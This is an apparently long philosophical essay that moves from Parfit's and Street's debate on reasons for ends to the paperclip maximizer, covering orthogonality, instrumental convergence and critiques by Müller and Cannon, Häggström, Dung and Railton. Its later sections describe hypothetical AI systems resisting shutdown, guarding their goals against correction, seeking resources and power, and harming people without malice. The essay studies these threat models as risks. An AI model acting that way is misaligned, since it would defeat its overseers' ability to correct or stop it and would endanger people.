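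The philosopher Julia Markovits suggested that a desire is justified when it fits with a person's other desires, as a belief may be justified when it fits with their other beliefs. Parfit answers that beliefs conflict when they cannot all be true, whereas desires conflict only when a person cannot satisfy them all. Someone who wants to save one person's life and another person's sight, and cannot do both, is not irrational. It would also be strange to avoid agony in order to make one's desires more coherent.

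This is a good argument against treating consistency as the source of all reasons. But Parfit goes further and claims that if even agony doesn't matter, nothing does. Street would say that agony matters a great deal to the people who suffer it and to those who care about them. Parfit regards this as a fact about their psychology, not about reasons. To show that they also need facts about reasons, he has to explain how anyone could know such facts.

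Street presses this point by comparing believers in objective ends with someone who is sure she has won the lottery before hearing the result. There are countless coherent sets of values, and Street thinks it would be extraordinary luck if evolution had given humans the true one. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit replied that nobody could show that a clock was right without assuming something about the time, but that the clock might still be right. One can also reply that sets of values, unlike lottery tickets, need not all start with the same odds. Agony, for example, seems far more likely to be bad than good. These replies are fair, but a Caligula who was confident in his own values could make them too.

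Even if Parfit is right about agony, he needs another argument about the man who counts grass without enjoying it. Anyone who has been in agony knows something that counts against it, but nothing similar counts against a large number of counted blades. Parfit would have to show that nothing counts in its favour, which is harder because he accepts parsley on the moon as an excellent whim. If liking the idea is enough to make it one, a man may simply like the idea of a fully counted lawn. Parfit could reply that a whim is not worth a lifetime, but he would then be saying that the man cares too much about it, and he would need to explain how much is too much.

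To call the grass counter irrational, Korsgaard would have to show that acting at all commits him to some end that he neglects by counting. Enoch, who believes in objective reasons, would have to find one that the man is ignoring. Street has less to prove, but she can call the counting irrational only if it conflicts with the man's own values. If he also longed to be remembered as a mathematician, she could tell him that he was wasting his life. Otherwise she could tell him only that she would hate to live like that.

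## The paperclip maximizer

A man who counts blades of grass affects other people very little, because one person can only count so many in a lifetime. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom imagines an artificial intelligence with an equally odd final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as possible, which became the standard example. He thinks a machine with one of these goals would be easier to build than one with human values.

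### Where the paperclips came from

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom mentions paperclips twice, first as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal, to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Later he attributes the paperclip goal to well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, but he does not say what the mistake was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentioned a machine devoted to making endless paperclips in a mailing-list message that March, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. This doesn't settle who thought of it first, since people write papers well before they present them. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript, Yudkowsky says that as far as he knows the example is his, though it could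 still be Bostrom's. The older text of LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom.

The two men also used the example differently. In the version most people know, a factory owner carelessly tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too well. Yudkowsky told Harris that this version had distorted his idea. He didn't think anyone at Google was dumb enough to ask for paperclips, but he worried that programmers would try to give a machine a decent goal, fail because the job is technically difficult, and end up with what amounts to a random one. A tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip might happen to be what best satisfied that goal.

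Nobody ever wanted paperclips in Yudkowsky's version, unlike in the factory story, where somebody wanted at least a few. "Paperclips" can stand for any goal that is worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". Yudkowsky has a lot of sympathy for people who hope that cleverer beings will create something wonderful that humans have never thought of, and he would consider such a future valuable. But he thinks the paperclips are not wonderful in this way, however long one considers them. The example therefore includes a judgement about ends from the start, even though the machine does not make it.

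### Building the machine

Building a paperclip maximizer requires a way to score outcomes, beliefs about what different actions would lead to, and a rule for choosing among those actions.

The scores come from a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. The simplest one here counts paperclips. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky also weights each clip by the number of seconds it lasts, so one clip lasting two centuries counts as much as two clips lasting one century each. A machine with this function would work hard to prevent rust, but its score would not depend on whether any clip held two sheets of paper together, because the function does not include paper.

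The machine's beliefs are probabilities. For example, it might be certain that its old factory works and think a new design has a 60 percent chance of working.

The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes this weighted average in roughly this form:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a)

Here *a* is the act and *s* is one way the world might be. Cr(s) is the agent's credence in *s*, meaning how strongly it believes *s* is true, and U(s, a) is the utility of doing *a* if *s* is true. The Σ denotes a sum over all the ways the world might be.

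Suppose the old factory would certainly make a million paperclips, while the new one has a 60 percent chance of making two million and a 40 percent chance of making none. The old factory has an expected utility of 1,000,000. The new one has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2,000,000 + 0.4 × 0, or 1,200,000, so the machine builds the new one despite the risk of making none.

Many people would take the sure million if the prizes were in dollars, and this need not be irrational, because a second million usually changes a person's life less than the first. If a woman's utility is the square root of her dollars, the sure million gives her 1,000 units and the gamble about 849, so she maximizes expected utility by taking the sure million. The paperclip maximizer gambles because its utility function values each additional clip equally.

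Now suppose an engineer can test whether the new design works before the machine has to choose. If it works, the machine will build the new factory and get two million clips, and if not, it will keep the old one and get a million. Before the test, its expected output is 0.6 × 2,000,000 + 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 1,600,000 clips, so the test is worth 400,000 clips.

A paperclip maximizer has a reason to do science even if it has no curiosity. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Orthogonality Thesis* against people who expect such a machine to fall behind more inquisitive minds because it would never study electromagnetism. If studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, a machine at least as clever as those people would notice this too.

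### Three trades and three lost clips

The maximizer ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. If factory A makes more clips than B, and B makes more than C, then A makes more than C. An agent without a single score might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as the board of directors did in its votes.

Suppose such an agent owns factory A and a box of paperclips, and will pay one clip to exchange a factory for one it prefers. A trader offers it factory C for A and a clip, then B for C and a clip, and finally A for B and a clip. The agent accepts each trade, and ends up owning factory A again with three fewer clips. The trader can repeat the cycle until the box is empty.

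Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has lost something by its own standard, since it would rather have kept A and the three clips. A critic can therefore call its preferences inconsistent without having an opinion about factories or paperclips. But the agent loses only if it meets the trader. Bostrom says that an agent with inconsistent beliefs may lose little by not correcting them, and may save some effort, if it expects no clever bookies or never bets.

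John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same goes for any other odds.
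- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up a guaranteed B for a gamble between A and C if A is likely enough, but not if C is likely enough.

The paperclip maximizer meets all four, because it ranks every option by its expected number of clips, so it is a coherent agent.

A machine could count lives saved instead of paperclips. If one plan will certainly save a million people, and another has a 60 percent chance of saving two million and a 40 percent chance of saving nobody, the machine will calculate that the second plan's expected total is 1.2 million and take the gamble. It meets the same four conditions, and no trader can profit by leading it through a cycle of trades. A machine that counted people killed would meet them too, because the conditions concern only how preferences fit together, and A, B and C can be anything.

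(Some readers will dislike the gamble more when lives are at stake. They are objecting to a utility function in which the second million lives counts for as much as the first. A more cautious life-saving machine could be just as coherent.)

So anyone who would welcome the machine that saves lives but dread the one that makes paperclips must be judging them by something other than coherence.

### Will a clever machine be coherent?

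Writers on AI risk have often argued that an agent that does not maximize expected utility can be exploited through money pumps, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would not leave itself open to this. They conclude that such an AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, so it would have the same structure as the paperclip maximizer, whatever its goal.

Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result doesn't address exploitation. Money-pump arguments address it but need extra assumptions, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness relies on a doubtful assumption.

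Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg, but she may still prefer neither. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one cannot be an expected utility maximizer.

Thornley points out that a trader can't exploit the gap if she follows a policy of never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. Suppose he offers her the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar. She has no preference, so she may accept. If he then offers her the egg, without the dollar, in exchange for the album, accepting would leave her a dollar poorer for nothing. Under this policy she refuses and keeps the album, because she has already given up the egg with a dollar. The policy protects her from every such scheme, and given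 some modest assumptions it never requires her to act against a preference.

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour, whereas Thornley asks how an AI will decide. They may disagree less than they seem to. Someone watching the woman refuse the second trade could say that she ranks the album above the egg and predict her choice correctly, even though she has no such ranking.

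Bales finds a different gap, in the case for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers two million clips to one million, and one million to the destruction of every clip, but will not risk destruction to get from one million to two, however small the risk. If it has two million clips, it will give up one to remove a 10 percent risk of losing them all, and it will do the same to remove a risk of 1 percent or one in a billion. This is strange, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a little safety in return. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the fullest defence of this kind of reasoning, likewise offers compelling money pumps for the other three conditions but not for continuity.

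AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that these arguments suggest some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent but do not show that it must be. This may be the most reasonable conclusion. A company whose trading program keeps buying back its own shares at a loss will repair the program, but it may never notice an inconsistency that nobody exploits. Bales adds that working out what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop sometimes matters more than finding the right formal model of its decisions.

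This dispute is about how closely real machines will resemble the paperclip maximizer. It does not show that the maximizer is impossible, since anyone imagining it can suppose that it is coherent.

### Any goal with any intelligence

Yudkowsky told Harris that people tend to have one of two reactions to the paperclip maximizer. Those who respect intelligence wonder why something so clever would make paperclips. Those who see AI as lifeless machinery think it would obviously keep making paperclips forever, but cannot believe it would become powerful.

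Bostrom answers the first reaction with his orthogonality thesis. He describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where more or less every point represents a possible agent. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about which agents are possible. It does not imply that any of them are likely, or that it is easy to give a machine the goal one wants. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for sliding from this modest claim to a much stronger one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation and so should expect AI to be hostile. That inference is mistaken because a possible outcome can still be very unlikely, such as shuffling a pack of cards into perfect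 order. To show that a machine with a senseless goal is likely, one needs evidence about how people build machines.

To show that such a machine is possible, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty earning the money. They would build factories, look for better methods, and keep growing food in the meantime. How many clips a plan will produce is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on why someone asks it. A machine could therefore work out the same answers and act on them without being paid.

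He distinguishes two forms of the thesis. In the weak form, an agent that pursues paperclips for their own sake is possible. In the strong form, such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of anything about itself, so it can be as good at making paperclips as people doing it for money. Neither form covers goals that are impossible to achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

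The alien example makes the weak form very plausible. The strong form needs more support, because the paid workers have a reason for making paperclips that they can defend to themselves, and the machine does not. Yudkowsky accepts that any special difficulties the machine faced from reflecting on its goal would count against his thesis.

### What almost every goal requires

Bostrom argues that we can predict some of what a machine would do even if it could have almost any goal, because certain means are useful for a very wide range of ends. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

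A paperclip maximizer will usually make fewer clips if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if survival is not one of its goals. It also has reasons to become more intelligent, improve its technology, and acquire matter and energy. A machine whose only goal is to calculate pi has the same reasons. Either machine may harm people without ill will, because people use resources that it needs and might try to stop it.

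The paperclip maximizer also has a reason to keep its goal. It judges any proposal by how many paperclips would result, and there would be fewer if its engineers made it want staples instead. Yudkowsky compares this to Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. In 2003, Bostrom used similar reasoning to argue that a superintelligence that begins with a friendly goal will not deliberately get rid of it, just as a friend who really cares about you does not want to become someone who would hurt you. But the same reasoning also applies to a superintelligence that begins with a bad goal.

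There are exceptions here too. An agent might change its goal to persuade others to trust it, for example, if their cooperation were valuable enough. But it would use its present goal to decide whether the change was worthwhile.

Bostrom argues that a modest goal may not be safer, using the example of a machine whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and is 99 percent sure that it counted correctly. Another check might raise this to 99.9 percent, and a better measuring device to 99.99 percent. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the machine's goal gives no weight to what checking uses up, and no other action would serve that goal better, it will keep checking and acquiring equipment to check with. It would stop if its goal also gave some weight to the equipment it used up.

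Mathematical work supports part of the convergence thesis. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner studied agents that move between states and earn a reward that depends on which states they visit. He proved that in a range of reasonable situations, most reward functions make it best to stay active and keep options open.

To see why, suppose a machine can either shut down or walk into a hall with three exits. Each of the four endings has a reward, and we know nothing about which is highest. Only one of the four involves shutting down, so in three-quarters of cases the machine does best by entering the hall, even if it places no value on the hall itself.

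"Most" here refers to all the reward functions someone could write down, and engineers do not choose among them at random. If they reward the machine for shutting down when asked, the odds in the example no longer apply. Turner also extended his results to many agents that do not choose perfectly, so the pattern does not depend on superhuman skill. Bostrom adds that an agent may not try to acquire more resources if it faces strong rivals or finds new resources hard to get. Even when an agent has these reasons, nobody can predict exactly how it would act on them.

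### Do these writers deny that some ends are worth having?

The paperclip maximizer, a highly intelligent machine with a pointless goal, seems to illustrate Hume's view that reason cannot judge ends. The orthogonality thesis would be easier to defend if Hume were right, because if beliefs alone never motivate anyone, no amount of knowledge could motivate the machine to give up paperclips.

But Bostrom says his thesis does not depend on this. Even if Hume was wrong, and the belief that something is good can move a person by itself, the machine might have a stronger desire that always overrides that belief. It might be highly intelligent without ever forming the belief. Or its mind might be so alien that it contains nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

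Bostrom then discusses Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom writes that he need "take no stand" on whether the man is irrational, as long as readers grant that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man could plan superbly whether or not he is irrational, and the thesis is about skill at planning, not rationality in any fuller sense.

Bostrom goes further, arguing that the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully comprehends them must act on them. An agent, he says, might have perfect instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty that full comprehension requires. Similarly, a deaf engineer might predict every vibration in a concert hall without knowing what the audience enjoys.

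This neutrality is sensible because Bostrom is trying to work out what different systems would do, and proving that a machine is not fully rational would not protect anyone from it. But the neutrality depends on his narrow definition of intelligence. The 2003 paper defined a superintelligence more broadly, as something that vastly outperforms humans in practically every field, including "general wisdom". If wisdom includes knowing what is worth wanting and acting on it, it is hard to see how such a being could devote itself to paperclips.

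Yudkowsky makes a firmer claim in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), which is that for any argument, there is a possible mind that it would not convince. He treats a mind as a physical system. Suppose a transistor in it outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. Someone could build a very similar mind with an extra part that changes the output to −3 volts at that moment. Whether an argument compels a mind therefore depends on how the mind works.

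If this is right, nobody can rely on a moral truth being so persuasive that every intelligent machine will discover and obey it. This doesn't show that there are no moral truths, because Yudkowsky's argument applies to facts as well. After drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, one mind might put the chance that the next is red at 5/7. Another, with different initial assumptions, could reason just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. The barrel still contains a definite number of red balls, even though the two minds disagree. Yudkowsky concludes that objectivity, whatever it is, cannot require an argument that would convince every possible mind.

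Someone who believes in objective ends can therefore accept everything he says about the gray man. But a mind that is wrong about the barrel will lose bets, which will usually interfere with its plans, whereas a paperclip maximizer can ignore morality without making fewer paperclips. The believer is left in the awkward position of saying that the maximizer is making a mistake that might never affect anything it cares about.

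In the later article on orthogonality, Yudkowsky denies that his thesis is a form of moral relativism. He thinks the machine works only by answering factual questions, such as which plan leads to the most clips. When it takes someone apart for materials, it is not disagreeing with them about the value of human life, because that question plays no part in its decisions. So people who watched it work would learn nothing about whether paperclips are as worthwhile as lives.

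Yudkowsky rejects the view that anyone who understands what is right must be moved by it. Bostrom leaves room for that view by supposing that the machine doesn't fully comprehend moral facts. Yudkowsky regards this sort of reply as redefining "understanding". His machine could predict with extreme accuracy everything people would say and think about goodness. He told Harris that one can know all there is to know about what is good "and still make paperclips". Both expect the machine to go on making clips, so they may disagree less about the machine than about what counts as comprehension.

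Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares replaced the paperclips with tiny titanium cubes in *Orthogonality* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person who must sell cubes to feed a family would not quit out of boredom, and neither would a machine whose actions depend only on what produces the most cubes. The machine could get top marks on a written ethics exam, but its answers would have no effect on what it did.

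They also tell a story about intelligent birds who feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones, so that thirteen is correct and nine is not. One bird, who seems to express the writers' own view, says "prime" is the true answer to a question birds are born to ask. An alien who doesn't care about stones is not wrong about the answer, just as an alien without a sense of humour does not prove that no jokes are funny. The bird cannot make nine correct by deciding it is, but there is no "cosmic measuring stick" outside the birds either.

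This is close to Street's position, and it goes well beyond the orthogonality thesis. The argument about the cubes would work just as well if there were a measuring stick outside everyone, as long as a machine could be built to ignore it. The comparison with humour does not show that there is no such stick, because it assumes that cruelty is wrong in much the same way as a joke is funny, which Parfit would deny. He could say that a machine that understands agony and is not moved by it has overlooked a reason to prevent it, whereas an alien who never laughs has not overlooked a reason to laugh. He could say this and still agree with Bostrom that the machine is extremely intelligent.

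## A superintelligence that can question its own goal

The paperclip maximizer is always working out how to make more paperclips, but it never considers whether to make them at all. A woman who has spent ten years making paperclips could look at a warehouse full of them and decide to do something else with her life. If the machine is cleverer than she is at almost everything, it seems odd that it can't do this too.

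Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this oddity exposes a flaw in the usual argument for fearing such machines. As they state it, the argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

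They think both premises are true but that the conclusion does not follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each premise. The same mistake would be to argue that because every bank lends money and the Thames has two banks, the banks of the Thames lend money.

People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because they imagine a mind like a human one, only much better. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis relies on Bostrom's narrower definition, skill in reaching a given goal, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence, so the thesis covers only part of the mind, and the rest might still change the goal.

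### Two attempts at a repair

The argument would be valid if both premises were about general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis would then have to hold for a mind that can reflect on its goals, as people do. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that a crushing win is not the point of the game, or may stop playing because something more important has come up. Someone raised to count grains of sand could decide that he was wasting his time.

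Müller and Cannon list four ways a superintelligence might fail to question its goals and act on the result: it might be unable to reflect on them, be able to but never do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. Since people sometimes reflect, revise and act accordingly, Müller and Cannon think anyone who expects a superior mind to fail at one of these steps should explain why.

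The other way to repair the argument is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. But programs that play Go better than any human already exist, and they aren't dangerous, because they only evaluate positions on the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider its situation outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent.

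Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that could escape human control would have to think like the general, and they ask why it wouldn't also question its own goal. They imagine an improved Go program that can work out that killing all humans would raise its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them that the program could have the first thought but not the second.

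The general is an awkward example for them. She gives up the battle to win the war, and nothing in the story requires her to ask whether the war is worth fighting. She can keep changing her view of the problem while serving an aim that her government gave her. A Go program could similarly reason about power stations, bribery and human psychology only as means to winning. It would still need some reason to question that aim.

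### Marcuse's complaint in another form

Müller and Cannon do not mention Marcuse, but he would have recognised their objection to a picture of intelligence in which somebody else supplies the goals. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the standard approach in AI: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go". Marcuse's industrial worker was in much the same position as these machines, free only to find the best means to a goal he did not set.

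Müller and Cannon also observe that, on the instrumental view, choosing between two utility functions would require a superior goal that makes one of them better. This is close to Horkheimer's complaint that once reason is only about means, people can compare two aims only as means to a third.

However, Marcuse was describing a loss. He thought people had once expected more of reason and could do so again. An engineer who builds a Go program that can't judge ends hasn't taken anything away from it. Müller and Cannon make a claim about what general intelligence includes, and a defender of the orthogonality thesis could simply give the missing capacity a different name. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) does this, keeping the thesis but treating the failure to ask whether a goal deserves pursuit as a lack of wisdom, not of intelligence. This distinction is clear, but it leaves open whether a machine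 could become superintelligent without becoming wise.

The ability to ask whether an end is worth having does not guarantee a good answer either. Gibbard's coherent Caligula could consider his taste for other people's suffering carefully and decide to keep it. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that one could save the argument for danger by saying that all goals are equally good, which would leave nothing to discover by reflecting on them. But they think anyone who makes this claim should do so openly, and could then call human extinction a "risk" only by the standards of their own ethics, with no way to discuss whether those standards were better than anyone else's.

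Häggström (2021) calls this a straw man in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He is highly sceptical of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, yet he argues about the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He is right that a person can oppose extinction and give reasons against it without believing in objective ends.

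### By what standard would it decide?

Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and he considers four possible failures. A superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals, since people can. It would also act on any goal it adopted, because AI theory defines a system's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. How often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question. His argument depends on the fourth possibility, that it would reflect and then keep its goal.

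A maximizer might also consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. As with the proposed switch to staples, it would still judge the change by how many paperclips would result, so it would nearly always refuse.

Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful machine captures the maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximizer adopts the new goal because it works out that obeying will produce more paperclips.

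The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine could not look past paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is a little too easy, since the same reasoning implies that a man who loses interest in stamps after forty years never collected them for their own sake. Häggström later admitted that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a permanently stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

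He also replies to Müller and Cannon's claim that the Go program cannot reach certain thoughts. He says it can consider any of them, but considering a claim is different from accepting it. A cleverer agent is less likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer victories at Go, then killing everyone does not have negative utility when the number of victories stays the same, and a clever program will see that.

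But this holds only if the program measures everything in victories. Most people who say that killing everyone would be bad do not mean that it would reduce anyone's wins at Go. Häggström therefore tries a meaning of "bad" that does not depend on the program's goal, such as the number of violations of the Ten Commandments. The program could agree that killing everyone would greatly increase that number and still go ahead, because its goal is to win at Go, not to obey the commandments.

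Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, likewise argues that a superintelligence might be excellent at moral reasoning and able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it.

People do change their final goals, however, so Dung has to explain why machines would be different. He suggests that people's real final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This is hard to believe of someone who starves himself to death for a political cause. His other suggestion, that humans and AI systems are very different creatures, seems more promising. The woman in the paperclip factory also cares about her friends, her health and whether her work is useful to anyone, and she can judge her job by these other concerns. The maximizer has no other concern by which to judge its goal. Häggström similarly thinks that people try out different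 aims because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any.

So the replies work well for a machine that uses one fixed goal to assess everything, including changes to that goal. They work less well for a machine with several competing aims, because it might use some of them to criticise the others. Even then, it would be judging by aims it already had, and people might not recognise any of them as decent.

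### May a rational agent simply change its mind?

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues against an idea both replies share, that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to an end it has. Once an agent has abandoned the goal of making paperclips, it no longer has that end, so it is not irrational for failing to take the means to it. Similarly, a student who has given up learning Italian is not irrational for failing to practise his verbs.

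The argument seems right about the student, who may just lose interest. But a machine that has to choose whether to rewrite its goal makes that choice while its goal is still to make paperclips. The paper gives a good reason to doubt that rationality requires goal preservation, but a machine could preserve its goal anyway because of how it works.

In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors adds that a person who thinks an act is wrong may have a reason not to become someone who would do it. Arguments for goal preservation can't rely on this reason, because the theory they support doesn't assume moral realism. This somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's comparison of the maximizer with Gandhi. Gandhi's belief that killing is wrong may be why he refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, but the maximizer has no similar belief about wanting staples.

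### If moral truths could move the machine

Häggström says three things would have to be true to defeat most of his reasoning, and he calls them the "Moral Realism Tall Order". There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and learning it must compel the agent to act accordingly. Even if it is true that one should not kill people for paperclips, that won't protect anyone if the machine cannot find this out, or finds out and is indifferent.

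In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) had already discussed moral realism as one of four challenges to the theory of AI goals. He judged all four far from conclusive.

Dung takes the argument seriously because many specialists accept its parts. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35 percent of those working on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily bring motivation (or a reason to act) with them, was favoured by 41.18 percent, while 44.80 percent favoured externalism, which denies this. The survey had no question about scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, but Dung says this view plays only a minor role in current debates.

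These figures do not show how many people hold both realism and internalism. The overlap could be anywhere from 6.5 to 41 percent. If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be about 27 percent (0.6535 × 0.4118), but Dung thinks realists are more likely to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Even if moral judgements did motivate it, a stronger motive might outweigh them.

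Dung grants the strong version anyway, and answers it with the amoralist, someone who understands moral theory very well but feels no inclination to follow it. This might be a professor who publishes on ethics and gives other people excellent advice. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they deny that he sincerely judges that he ought to be kind. They say that he uses "ought" without fully meaning it, or lacks the real concept.

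Internalism therefore restricts what counts as a moral judgement, but it does not predict that clever agents will be good. Similarly, if a club counts people as members only while they pay their subscriptions, all its members have paid, but the definition does not cause anyone to pay. A superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist would conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgement, but Dung remarks that this "is not comforting".

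A more ambitious realist could resist this by following Socrates, who held that nobody does wrong knowingly. On this view, the professor is missing some knowledge that a superintelligence ought to have. But the professor accurately predicts what people will call wrong and can explain why. If he lacks only the knowledge that would motivate him to act rightly, this need not make any of his plans fail. The realist needs to show that an agent without this knowledge would also do worse at other things.

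*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. If moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, it sees a decent chance that humans and AI will come to agree on values, and it expects a machine that is a genuine moral agent to follow the true values whether or not its designers want it to. But it also notes that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and the maximizer could break them without making fewer paperclips.

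Even a machine that obeyed the true morality might not spare humanity. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to rearrange matter, including human brains, into whatever form feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximize pleasure. Müller and Cannon also see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it.

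### How much does the argument for danger need?

An argument that AI poses a risk can succeed without showing that a superintelligence will keep a bad goal. Häggström reasons that if the Tall Order is true, the argument fails, and if it is false, the argument seems to work. Since nobody can be certain that it is true, some risk remains. Someone who gave it a 25% chance of being true would still have to take seriously the 75% chance that it is false.

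*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also treats orthogonality as the modest claim that skill in means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare or "the objective moral good". Müller and Cannon have shown that a general intelligence might question its goal, but to dismiss the danger they would have to show that it very probably would, and that it would then choose well.

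But because the thesis is modest, it supports only a modest warning. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argued that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that he argued only against the extreme opposing view that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a few goals. A weaker view could still be true, that the usual ways of becoming intelligent make some goals much more likely than others.

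### Does learning about the world teach an agent to care?

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethical considerations. Removing the second ability would then seriously damage the first. If engineers could instead add ethics to a finished general intelligence, they could presumably also take it out without making the machine any less clever.

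Railton's argument begins with infants. A baby depends on the people around her, so she has to learn to predict them, and to do this well she must represent their desires and beliefs even when they differ from her own. She also has to trust people before she has proof that they are reliable, because otherwise she would never have the experiences that show her whom to trust. In their second year, toddlers will try to help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward. At three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton reports the claim that a two-year-old solves problems on her own about as well as a chimpanzee, and he attributes much of what humans achieve later to language and cooperation.

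This makes it plausible that human intelligence and human morality develop together. The connection is weaker at the point that matters for the maximizer, because an agent can be very good at representing what other people want, as a confidence trickster is, without giving it any weight. Railton cites research in which psychopaths show serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. But he acknowledges that manipulative people can be intelligent and succeed for a long time by exploiting others' trust.

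He replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one. Self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each kept its data to itself for strategic advantage. But a thousand copies of the paperclip maximizer could pool their data without caring about anyone else, and they could read the books that more cooperative creatures had already written. Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that people are more valuable as partners than "as peons or fodder", but a machine that valued people only as partners would have no reason to spare them once it found better partners.

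Dung points out that Railton's hypothesis is, strictly speaking, compatible with orthogonality, since it does not rule out an immoral superintelligence. If Railton is right, such a machine is unlikely, which would be enough to weaken the case for danger.

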